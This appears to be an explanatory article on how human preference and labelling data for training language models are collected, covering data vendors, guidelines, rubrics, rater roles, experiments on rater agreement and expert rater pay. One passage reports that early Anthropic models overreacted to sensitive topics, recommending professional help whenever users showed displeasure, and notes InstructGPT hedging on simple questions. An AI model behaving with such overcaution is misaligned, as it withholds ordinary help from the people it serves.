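# Independent Raters and Standardised Review in Collecting Preference and Labelling Data

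## How preference and label data are collected, and by whom

Preference and labelling data are records of human judgement about what AI systems produce. A person reads one or more answers from a language model and notes which is better, how good each one is, or what kind of fault it contains. Developers train models on these records and use them to score finished models. Raters range from crowdworkers, who pick up small paid tasks online, to physicians and software engineers. Many work through data companies that sell the results to developers.

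The best-known use of preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. Developers need human judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert adds a practical reason in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on the method: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He also calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

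In an invented example, a parent tells a chatbot that their two-month-old has a fever and asks what to do. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is short, and its first line is an instruction to go to urgent care. Answer B is longer and better laid out, but it contains no clear instruction to go. A physician working as a rater, the person who judges an item first, reads both answers and prefers A.

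### Kinds of data and their uses

The physician's choice is a comparison, and comparisons usually record how much better the preferred answer is as well as which answer is preferred. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 items, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters six steps, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, plus an option for "neither response is valid". Raters can also rank a longer list. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed raters between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Because a comparison is relative, the preferred answer may be wrong, as Lambert points out, but less wrong than the other one.

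Developers train chatbots on comparisons in two main ways. They can build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answer people would prefer and then scores the chatbot's answers during training. Or they can use direct preference training, which adjusts the chatbot on the pairs without a reward model. The best-known method of this kind is Direct Preference Optimization. The direct route is simpler, but Zhao (2026), in the university lecture *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, notes that biases from raters are harder to find when there is no separate reward model to inspect.

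A score rates one answer by itself, for example from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, the common practice is to train on rankings and keep scores as accompanying information, though some datasets create comparisons from scores by pairing the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

A category label records whether an answer belongs to some class. Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark, yes or no, whether an answer contained made-up information, gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. They dropped an earlier label, "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how people would eventually use the text. Labels like these are mostly used for evaluation and filtering.

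A written ideal answer is the kind of data that takes the most work to produce. The physician would ignore A and B and write the reply herself, and the model would learn by imitating it. The InstructGPT training set for this step contained about 13,000 prompts.

The last kind is a list of criteria. The physician might write "tells the parent to seek urgent care" and several less important items, and give each a weight. A judge, usually another model, then checks new answers against the list, and the weighted result becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a problem with one checkable answer as the simplest case, a list with a single criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, presents such lists as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended questions, where a program cannot match the answer against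 a correct one.

Any of these can also be used to test a model. Human preference was the main measure for InstructGPT, and raters chose the largest version's answers over those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about 85% of the time. The raters who produced the training data also did much of this judging, so the model might have learned to please one small group. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred the new model at about the same rate. This is a partial check, since both groups came from the same vendors.

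### From the developer to the delivered dataset

Suppose a developer wants human comparisons on health questions, including the fever question. The developer chooses the prompt and generates the two answers, preferably with a recent version of the model it is training. Lambert explains that comparisons between answers from closely related models work better in training than comparisons borrowed from elsewhere, so an old dataset is a poor substitute for a new one.

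The next step is a contract with a data company. The buyer and the company agree on instructions, which tend to be detailed and cover many corner cases and priorities. Lambert writes that a typical contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and he puts a smaller one at around $500,000. The raters and the buyer spend most of the first weeks learning to understand one another, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

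Data companies supply the raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. Three years later, Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed those who rated general, science and coding items, and a second company, Translated, managed those who rated items in other languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and coding raters needed work experience. Anthropic's published statements, quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), describe a similar arrangement in which several "data work platforms" engage and manage the workers.

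Raters often have to qualify before their work counts. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, raters first went through calibration, or practice with feedback. They judged 100 items with gold labels, which are reference answers experts set in advance, then received individual reports and reviewed their errors in groups. Only raters whose agreement with the gold labels met a threshold went on to live work.

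Now the fever question reaches the physician's screen. She reads the conversation, fills in the form and submits it, perhaps after looking something up. (The raters for HelpSteer3 could use a search engine but not a language model. They would also have skipped this question, because their instructions told them to flag requests for medical advice and leave them unrated.)

A reviewer may then check her work. In the standard set-up of Scale AI's *Rapid*, a general labelling product, one person attempts the task and a reviewer approves or fixes the result. Buyers can instead have three attempts collected and either merged automatically or returned unmerged. This choice matters for the fever question because if a reviewer changes A to B and the buyer receives only the final answer, the buyer can't tell that a physician chose A. HumanSignal, which makes labelling software, reminds reviewers that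 with a single layer of review, their own mistakes go straight into production.

Some projects add an adjudicator to settle disagreements. Meena, Skubisz and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs*, describe how their data company, Centific, does this for labels that mark personal information in text. At least two raters label each text. If their agreement is below 85%, the task is meant to go to an expert, who picks the better submission as the reference answer and corrects it where necessary. Checking is expensive, and in full production it covered only 10 to 15% of the data. For PhD-level reasoning problems, Scale AI's *building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* describes a procedure in which two experts solve the problem independently and discuss it if they differ, and then a third person checks the outcome. Wang and colleagues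 settled disagreements by averaging the three ratings closest to one another, and discarded the item if even those were too far apart.

Software now does part of the checking. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that check each annotation against the project's quality rules, while human experts review edge cases. The company also claims that the AI laboratories it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. That figure comes from the seller and measures whether buyers accept the data, so a dataset that left out urgent care could still pass if the buyer's specification left it out too.

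For the fever question, the developer receives a row in a file containing the prompt, the two answers, a number for the preference and perhaps a sentence or two of explanation.

### What guidelines, rubrics and templates fix

Three kinds of document stand between the physician's opinion and that row.

A guideline is a document that defines what raters should count as good, bad or belonging to a category, and which qualities they should put first. Under the HelpSteer3 guideline, raters ranking two answers should put correctness ahead of clarity, and lean towards the shorter answer if they consider the two tied. Priorities can change with the purpose of the data. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A conscientious rater could therefore have ranked the same two answers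 differently in the two phases.

A rubric is a list of separate criteria, usually with points, that a rater uses to score an answer. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants, includes a rubric for conversational quality that covers brevity, clarity and tone. Its instructions give extra weight to failures in delivering critical health information.

A template is a fixed form that a rating or its written justification must follow. In HelpSteer3, the explanation of a preference had to be 10 to 50 words long, avoid the first person, and open with a set sentence stating which response was better and by how much. Because of the first-person rule, a physician comparing two responses about a baby could write that B leaves out the referral, but not that she would be worried about the baby.

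The three often come bound together, as they do in HelpSteer3, where the one guideline contains scoring scales and the required wording as well.

In the fever case, the template asks the physician to score each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. She fills it in honestly:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Answer B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 19 |

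The rater's totals favour B by four points, yet she still prefers A, which is not necessarily a contradiction. B covers more ground and reads better, and she prefers A only because B fails to send this parent to urgent care, an omission the form has no box for. Her 5 for B's completeness is arguably too generous given that omission, but lowering it to 1, the lowest mark available, would only tie the totals at 15.

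Other forms give raters more discretion. HelpSteer3 had a separate score for overall helpfulness, which covered anything the other scales missed, and raters based the ranking mainly on that score instead of adding up the rest. On such a form, the physician could have ranked A first without being inconsistent.

### Recruited for judgement, scored on conformity

Data companies put effort into finding specialists like this physician. Wang and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists despite having the strongest models, and take this as a sign that specialist judgement remains valuable. Once she starts work, however, much of what the company measures is how closely she follows its instructions. The data company micro1 tracks reviewers' scores, time per task and adherence to guidelines, according to its worker guide *how quality works*. At Centific, managers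 used the rate at which reviewers accepted or corrected a rater's labels to help decide whom to retrain, whom to remove and whom to give more work.

Raters can be under considerable pressure. In 2026 the news outlet bianet interviewed a communications expert who had rated AI output for a leading laboratory and asked to remain anonymous. She said that the rubrics kept changing and team leads rarely answered questions. Her colleagues, many of them highly credentialed, worried openly that one poorly rated task could get them removed. This is a single account, and it doesn't establish how many raters were removed. Still, a rater with that fear has an obvious reason to make her preference match her totals.

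Buyers also have reasonable grounds for measuring how closely raters follow the guideline. When thousands of strangers label data, a departure from the guideline is often just a mistake, and a score of 4 is of little use if every rater means something different by it. But a rater can get a low conformity score either through carelessness or by noticing something the guideline's writers missed. How much weight the score deserves depends on why the rater was hired. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that testing raters against the designers' own labels suits a project in which raters stand in for the designers. It is less suitable when the developer hired a physician because she knows more about infants than the designers do.

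### Independent rating and rater discretion

Calling the physician's problem a loss of independence is ambiguous. It could mean a loss of independent rating or of rater discretion, and either can exist without the other. A rating is independent if the rater makes it before seeing anyone else's answer, human or machine. Rater discretion is the freedom to apply one's own standard instead of one set by others.

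In HelpSteer3, three to five people judged each item separately. They had little discretion because they all worked from the same written priorities, including the rule for ties.

A rater can have discretion without independence. Suppose a second physician opens the fever question and sees that the first physician chose A, along with the first physician's reasons. Her only instruction is to pick the answer she would want a parent to receive, so she can use whatever standard she likes and is free to choose B. But if she chooses A, nobody can tell how much the first physician influenced her, and the developer should not count her choice as a second independent opinion.

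Some projects let workers both create the material and judge it by their own standards. In early work from 2022, Anthropic had crowdworkers hold a conversation with the model and choose between two answers. It selected for prolific workers but, in a passage that *Decoding Alignment* quotes, said it did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality, so a worker with unusual standards could stay. A peer reviewer at micro1 can do neither, since the job is to check somebody else's finished task for accuracy and adherence to the guidelines.

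Keeping raters apart would therefore not change which answer scores higher. Five physicians could each fill in the four-box form alone and prefer answer A, yet give B the higher total. If the developer keeps only the totals, the dataset will show five independent ratings in favour of an answer that none of them would have chosen.

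## Deciding whose judgement a label should record

When five physicians prefer answer A but their form gives B the higher total, the developer must decide which result counts, and that depends on whose judgement it wanted to record. If it hired the physicians for their medical knowledge, their preference should stand and the form needs another criterion. If it hired them to apply its own priorities, the totals stand, though it may want to rethink those priorities. It is best to settle this before writing a guideline or recruiting anyone, because the answer determines how much discretion raters should have.

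### Recording opinions or applying a standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of labelling. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, and their disagreements are data. In prescriptive labelling, raters all apply one written standard, so a disagreement means that a rater misapplied the standard or that the standard has a gap. A researcher studying how people disagree about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company needs prescriptive ones because its moderation model has to apply the company's content policy, not the raters' opinions.

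Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better, but they object to datasets whose makers never chose between them, because such data neither captures an interpretable range of opinion nor applies one standard consistently. They reviewed 11 English datasets on hate speech and other abuse, and could not clearly assign two of them to either approach. Raters for one of these two were given 11 detailed criteria, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves the rater to decide what is problematic.

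Both approaches take a lot of work. Descriptive labelling needs dozens or even hundreds of raters from the right population to give a representative picture of opinion on a single item. One team that Röttger and colleagues cite gathered labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Without a reference answer, it is also hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake. Prescriptive labelling needs a guideline that covers nearly every case, and raters go back to their own judgement wherever it falls short. But because the standard is written down, outsiders can read it and object to it.

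To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 UK crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question with only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members.

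| What raters had | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa discounts the agreement that raters would reach by chance, which is why 73.9% agreement comes out as only 0.20.

Raters in the third group were given a definition and asked to be objective, yet they agreed with each other no more than the raters who reported their feelings. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts their raters disagreed about. A developer who gives raters a one-sentence definition of "harmful" is therefore probably collecting their opinions, not judgements made to a shared standard.

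The gap would likely be smaller on ordinary posts, because Röttger and colleagues wanted disagreement and used only posts that had split an earlier set of three raters two to one. More importantly, they measured agreement, not correctness. A guideline that counted every post with a swear word as hateful would probably also have produced high agreement.

### Three roles for a rater

The physician doesn't quite fit the choice between opinions and a standard. The developer isn't surveying her taste, and it didn't hire a physician just to repeat what the designers already think. The philosopher Coyne divides the roles more finely into three, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. An easy way to tell them apart is to ask what the designers should do when they disagree with a rater.

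If a rater's role is to stand in for the designers on cases they have no time to judge, the designers should overrule her when they disagree, because an answer they reject is wrong.

If a rater's role is to provide evidence, the designers should reconsider their own judgement when she disagrees with them, because she may know something they don't. Her evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's beliefs, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

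If a rater has authority, the designers should do as she decides, even if they still think she is wrong. Coyne doesn't believe that a lone crowdworker has this authority. He thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to let them decide. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

Each role leads to a different way of running the project:

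| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the designers' gold labels, or by agreement between raters | One answer; treat disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | By agreement between raters | Usually one answer |
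| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Not by agreement or gold labels | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Not by agreement or gold labels | By whatever rule is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

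Coyne's case for a single answer on factual questions draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time, and larger groups are right more often. The theorem doesn't apply if the raters share an error, or if the question is one of opinion. If 60% of a community finds a joke offensive and 40% does not, the developer wants to know that split, which a majority vote doesn't record.

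Prescriptive labelling suits extension, and descriptive labelling suits authority and evidence about opinion. Evidence about facts falls in between. A physician uses her own judgement, as in descriptive labelling, but if a second physician disagrees with her on a dose, at least one of them is probably wrong. A developer who wants her knowledge should therefore let her use her own judgement, but still investigate when physicians disagree.

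### Which roles can go together

Coyne thinks authority and evidence are the easiest to combine. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because of how courts choose jurors. He considers extension and evidence usually incompatible, since a rater can't aim at both the designers' opinion and the truth when these differ. The exception is a designer who only wants the truth recorded. That designer should choose raters who are good at finding the truth, whether or not they think like the designer.

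He calls it inconsistent to combine extension and authority. Authority depends on the raters being independent of the designers. The designers undermine that independence by choosing raters who agree with them, calibrating raters on worked examples and overriding those who stray.

This is too strong as a claim about whole projects, and some of the best counterexamples come from Coyne's own paper. He considers the objection that raters can't have authority because they answer to the designers, and replies that governments create independent agencies and then stay out of their decisions. A developer could likewise write the question, choose the voting rule and leave the answer to a representative panel. He also discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses written principles and a language model applies them to individual answers. The group has authority,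 and the model extends the group's judgement to new cases. Coyne calls this a mixture of authority and evidence, because he reserves "extension" for the designers' judgement. But it shows that one body can decide and another can apply the decision within the same project.

Calibration also damages a panel's authority less than Coyne suggests. A judge instructs jurors on the law before they deliberate, and the jury still decides the verdict. Practice examples can likewise explain how to use a form without taking away a panel's right to decide, but removing a member for voting differently from the designers does take it away. Coyne's claim holds in a narrower case, where one group of raters answers one question and the designers can still filter or overrule them on that question.

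Coyne names three ways in which projects go wrong when they mix roles carelessly. The first, self-defeat, happens when parts of a project work against each other, for instance when a developer asks raters to report community standards and then drops those who disagree with its staff. The second, fragmentation, happens when the instructions don't specify a role. One rater guesses at company policy, another consults her conscience and a third imagines public opinion, but their labels are recorded together as the same kind of data. His example is an InstructGPT instruction that asked raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without explaining by whose standard. He suggests that such instructions may partly explain the low agreement often reported for preference data. He does not test this, although the results from the short-definition group in the Röttger experiment are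 consistent with it.

The third is misattribution, a mismatch between what a developer tells the public and what it does. A company might announce that independent experts judged its model when it had screened those experts for agreement and corrected their answers. If the model then causes harm, the experts appear partly responsible, although the company kept nearly all the control.

### Two designs from 2022

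Two early and influential projects differed on whose judgement to record. Both are several years old, but their makers were unusually open about their choices.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions and hired a team of raters small enough to stay in close contact with. They chose raters partly for their ability to spot and respond to sensitive material, and partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. Coyne reports that candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time faced a "soft" rejection. Once work began, the researchers answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

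Coyne classes the project by Ouyang and colleagues as extension, citing a passage in which they write that they are aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. But the passage lists the raters' preferences first, the researchers' second, and then the influence of the customers whose prompts the researchers used. The project looks more like extension with much of the raters' own judgement left in. Ouyang and colleagues also asked raters to use their best judgement about what a user intended, and most comparisons had only one rater, so in most cases nobody could see whether another rater would have chosen differently.

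There is some evidence that the researchers' preferences reached the model through the raters. InstructGPT tended to hedge, even on simple questions with a fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, reasoning that people who wrote well would probably judge well too. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, so they did not filter workers for agreement.

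Coyne reasonably classes this design as evidence, but he also quotes the team as saying that its goal was to evaluate training techniques, not to define the two words. A team testing a method can leave open whose judgement it records, but a company that ships the resulting model has to decide, because the model will behave according to somebody's idea of "helpful" either way.

The crowdworkers were not entirely free either. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The researchers also invited selected workers to a Slack channel, which they say they used to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems. Coyne describes the channel as a place to discuss hard cases, and criticises it for mixing the researchers' judgement into the workers'. His criticism applies only to the extent that people used the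 channel that way. It applies more clearly to OpenAI's chat room, where researchers did answer questions about how to label, although this is a flaw only if OpenAI wanted the raters' independent judgement.

The agreement figures from the two projects measure different things. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while Anthropic's figure of about 63% is the agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues called their figure poor compared with similar work. It would be a serious fault in a project that uses raters to extend its designers' judgement, because the raters would often fail to judge as the designers would. If the aim is to collect independent evidence, however, researchers ask other people because they may judge differently.

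OpenAI's numbers are also little evidence that screening produced the agreement. The second group of raters, who evaluated the model but took no screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened group. Ouyang and colleagues did not try to measure the effect of screening, so this is only suggestive.

Relying on raters' own intuitions clearly made the labels less reliable on factual matters. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Someone who writes good conversation doesn't necessarily judge facts well, and the team had not selected workers for that ability.

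### Separating the dimensions of a task

Coyne's main advice is that a developer should divide the task into dimensions and choose a role for each, rather than look for a single role for the whole project. He would have designers decide on tone, because whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no factually correct answer, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. Raters with relevant knowledge should supply evidence about factual accuracy, and the community about what is offensive. A representative group of the public should have the authority to decide whether a chatbot takes a stance in a political controversy.

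He reasons that each dimension is judged by a different kind of standard. A dose is safe or unsafe whatever anyone believes, while whether a word is offensive depends on what people in a community believe. On some questions, reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing can settle the disagreement, so somebody has to decide. Labels such as "helpful" and "harmless" combine these dimensions, which makes them poor units for assigning a role.

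This leaves the problem of recombining the dimensions, and Coyne admits he has no general solution. He points out that any single preference score already contains some weighting of the dimensions, even if nobody chose it, and that a developer can also ask which role should set the weights.

Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic shows how hard this can be. The team collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, workers chose the more helpful answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the team used as an example of what to avoid. Earlier in the project, many of the trained models overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness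 not far enough, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

Apart from the weighting problem, the data contained little information about what an excellent answer to a harmful request would look like, because workers had picked out the worse answer each time. An excellent answer might explain why the request was harmful and try to change the person's mind. Bai and colleagues recommended that future teams have workers choose the best answer instead.

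### Asking about features and asking for a verdict

Splitting a task into parts can also change the judgement. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and a code of conduct for online comments. An item broke a rule if it had any of three features. For example, a meal broke the policy if it was high in sugar.

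The researchers collected judgements on 2,000 images or comments for each rule. For every item, 20 participants answered only whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. Another 20 saw the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Logically, the two methods should give the same result, because the rule is defined entirely by those features.

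Participants who judged the rule directly found fewer violations than other participants' answers about the features implied. On average, the gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, participants who saw the rule were also less likely to mark the feature as present. Missing context doesn't seem to explain the gap. In another version, Balagopalan and colleagues told participants the purpose of the feature questions, for instance that they were assessing clothes for an office or school, and the results still differed from direct verdicts.

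The difference also affected models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of models on violations inferred from the feature answers and another on direct verdicts, then tested both against new direct verdicts. The models trained on feature answers were less accurate and reported more false violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from deliberately corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels.

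This test favours the models trained on verdicts, because the researchers used verdicts as the correct answers. They defend this choice by arguing that a system meant to automate human judgement should match what people decide when they are judging. But they leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first or reach a verdict first. They suggest, as a possible explanation for the gap, that participants gave the benefit of the doubt when a verdict might harm somebody.

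(The terms can cause confusion here. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for questions about features, whereas Röttger and colleagues use it for questions about a rater's own opinion.)

The fever form resembles the feature questions because the physician scores four qualities and the verdict is the sum of her scores. Balagopalan and colleagues studied yes-or-no rules and crowdworkers, not experts comparing two chatbot answers, so their numbers don't show how far her totals will differ from her overall preference. Their results are still a reason for the developer to ask for that preference directly as well. This is compatible with Coyne's advice, because a developer can collect separate ratings for each dimension without assuming that a formula will combine them as a person would.

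### When there may be no preference to record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question the assumption made so far that raters have a judgement and the developer only has to decide whose to collect. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People also form opinions on the spot, using whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings of AI answers have the same problem, especially ratings that involve values, and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine ratings.

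In some datasets, the same person rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, about 20% of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where raters score how harmful a prompt is, the figure was about 36%. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

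Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and judged that 57% of them reflected no real preference. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figure does not mean that most ratings reflect no real preference. The classification is also partly circular. They distinguish a missing preference from an improvised one mainly by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about, so it is unsurprising that the inconsistent ratings of greetings were all classified as missing preferences.

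Rater inconsistency could still matter considerably in practice. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency pushes results in one direction instead of averaging out. Alternatively, people who rate almost everything as very harmful may have less room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

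They accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, particularly those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. They also reject inattention as a full explanation for inconsistent ratings, because raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Consistency alone is not enough, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers to a question the developer may not have meant to ask.

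How much it matters that a rater has no existing preference depends on her role. A rater who applies the designers' standard doesn't need a preference of her own, but she does need to apply the standard consistently. In a project that surveys opinion, missing preferences directly threaten the results, because the percentages describe a public opinion that may not exist. When raters' judgement is treated as authoritative, the lack of a prior view matters less if they examine the question carefully. People generally accept verdicts from jurors who had no view of the defendant before the trial, but those jurors hear the evidence and discuss it. A crowdworker who spends half a minute on a question she has never considered does neither. For any role, a simple precaution is to show raters a few items twice, some time apart, to check whether their answers are stable.

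### Roles for the fever question

In the case of the parent with the feverish two-month-old, accuracy is a matter of medical fact, so the physician's judgement is evidence of that fact. The developer should ask what she knows, let her look things up and, if a second physician disagrees, find out why.

Rating completeness involves two judgements. Any careful reader can check whether an answer tells the parent to go to urgent care, but deciding how serious it is to leave that out takes medical knowledge, so the physician should judge that too.

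The physician may be a poor judge of whether an answer is clear to the parents who will read it, because she already knows what a parent in this situation should do. The developer could get better evidence by showing each answer to a varied group of parents and asking what they would do next.

Tone belongs to the designers. Raters should apply the house style, and the designers can overrule them without much thought.

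Authority matters little in this case if physicians agree that the child needs urgent care. It would matter more for an older child with a mild fever, where sending every family to urgent care might catch a few serious illnesses but cause many needless trips. Physicians can estimate both numbers, but their training doesn't settle how many needless trips are justified to catch one serious illness. A representative panel of parents could decide that, provided the developer agreed in advance to accept the result. Otherwise the developer is making the decision and should say so publicly.

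The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each dimension, so it should also ask the physician which answer she would want this parent to receive. Her choice of A is medical evidence that, for a baby this young, a pleasant tone and a tidy layout can't make up for the missing instruction.

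## Selecting and screening skilled raters

If a developer treats the physician's choice as medical evidence, it has to find physicians, pay them and decide which ones to keep. It pays mainly for what they notice, such as the instruction missing from answer B. Experts can also write questions hard enough to expose a model's mistakes.

Raters' knowledge should matter more as models improve. Almost anyone can spot a gross mistake, so cheap raters may rank weak models about as well as expensive ones. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the research supporting the use of crowdworkers to evaluate machine translation was done on older systems, and its findings might not hold for better ones.

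### The market for experts

Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists for AI developers, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in January 2026. The company looks for astronomers, psychologists, comedians and investment bankers, among many others. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work.

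Pay varies widely. In the table below, the rates for the attorney, physicist and engineer come from PYMNTS, and those for the dermatologist, poet and video editor from Mint. The journalists were interviewed for Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) about their work on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, gives the figures for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company whose workers rate Google's Gemini.

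| Rater | US dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to 400 |
| Dermatologist | up to 250 |
| Condensed matter physicist | 170 |
| Poet | up to 150 |
| Software engineer | up to 120 |
| Video editor | up to 45 |
| Journalist on Outlier | about 17 to 35 |
| "Super rater" at GlobalLogic | 20 or more |
| Generalist rater at GlobalLogic | from 16 |

Most of the high figures are maximums from job adverts, so typical earnings are probably lower. Mercor's own figures, reported in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, are an average of $111 an hour for its experts and $31 for AI trainers in general. Companies also pay very different rates for similar expertise. In late 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, put the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance at $300 on the best-paying platform and $24 on the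 worst.

Higher pay does not always buy different work. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's super raters, who usually have a master's degree or doctorate, earn more than generalists for the same kind of work. According to Outlook Business, full-time super raters originally earned $28 to $32 an hour, and critics accuse GlobalLogic of replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones. GlobalLogic declined to comment for Fraizer's article. A buyer who wants to know what expertise went into a dataset therefore needs to know who rated which items, not just the average credentials of the workforce.

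Mercor's applicants first take a video interview conducted by an AI system. The company says a small percentage must also share their screens to show their work. bianet reports that interview systems of this kind assess pacing, enunciation and filler words as well as technical answers. Speaking fluently to a camera is a different skill from noticing an error such as a wrong dose. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2% of applicants, but a company can reach that rate by attracting a huge number of applicants, whatever its test measures. Some rejected applicants with doctorates said online that they could see no pattern in who was accepted.

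Hiring an expert doesn't guarantee that the expert does the rating. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and its spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

### Experts and crowds on the same translations

The clearest comparison between experts and general raters comes from machine translation and predates current models. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) mixed output from leading systems in a 2020 translation competition with human translations. For each language pair, crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same ten sets of translations on a scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked individual errors, and a major error usually counted five times as much as a minor one.

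| Where the human translations ranked among the ten | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 scale | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 7th |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 scale | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |
| Professionals, marking errors | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation even when they used the crowd's simple scale, so the error scheme can't be the reason. The human translation that the crowd ranked fifth was a paraphrase in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

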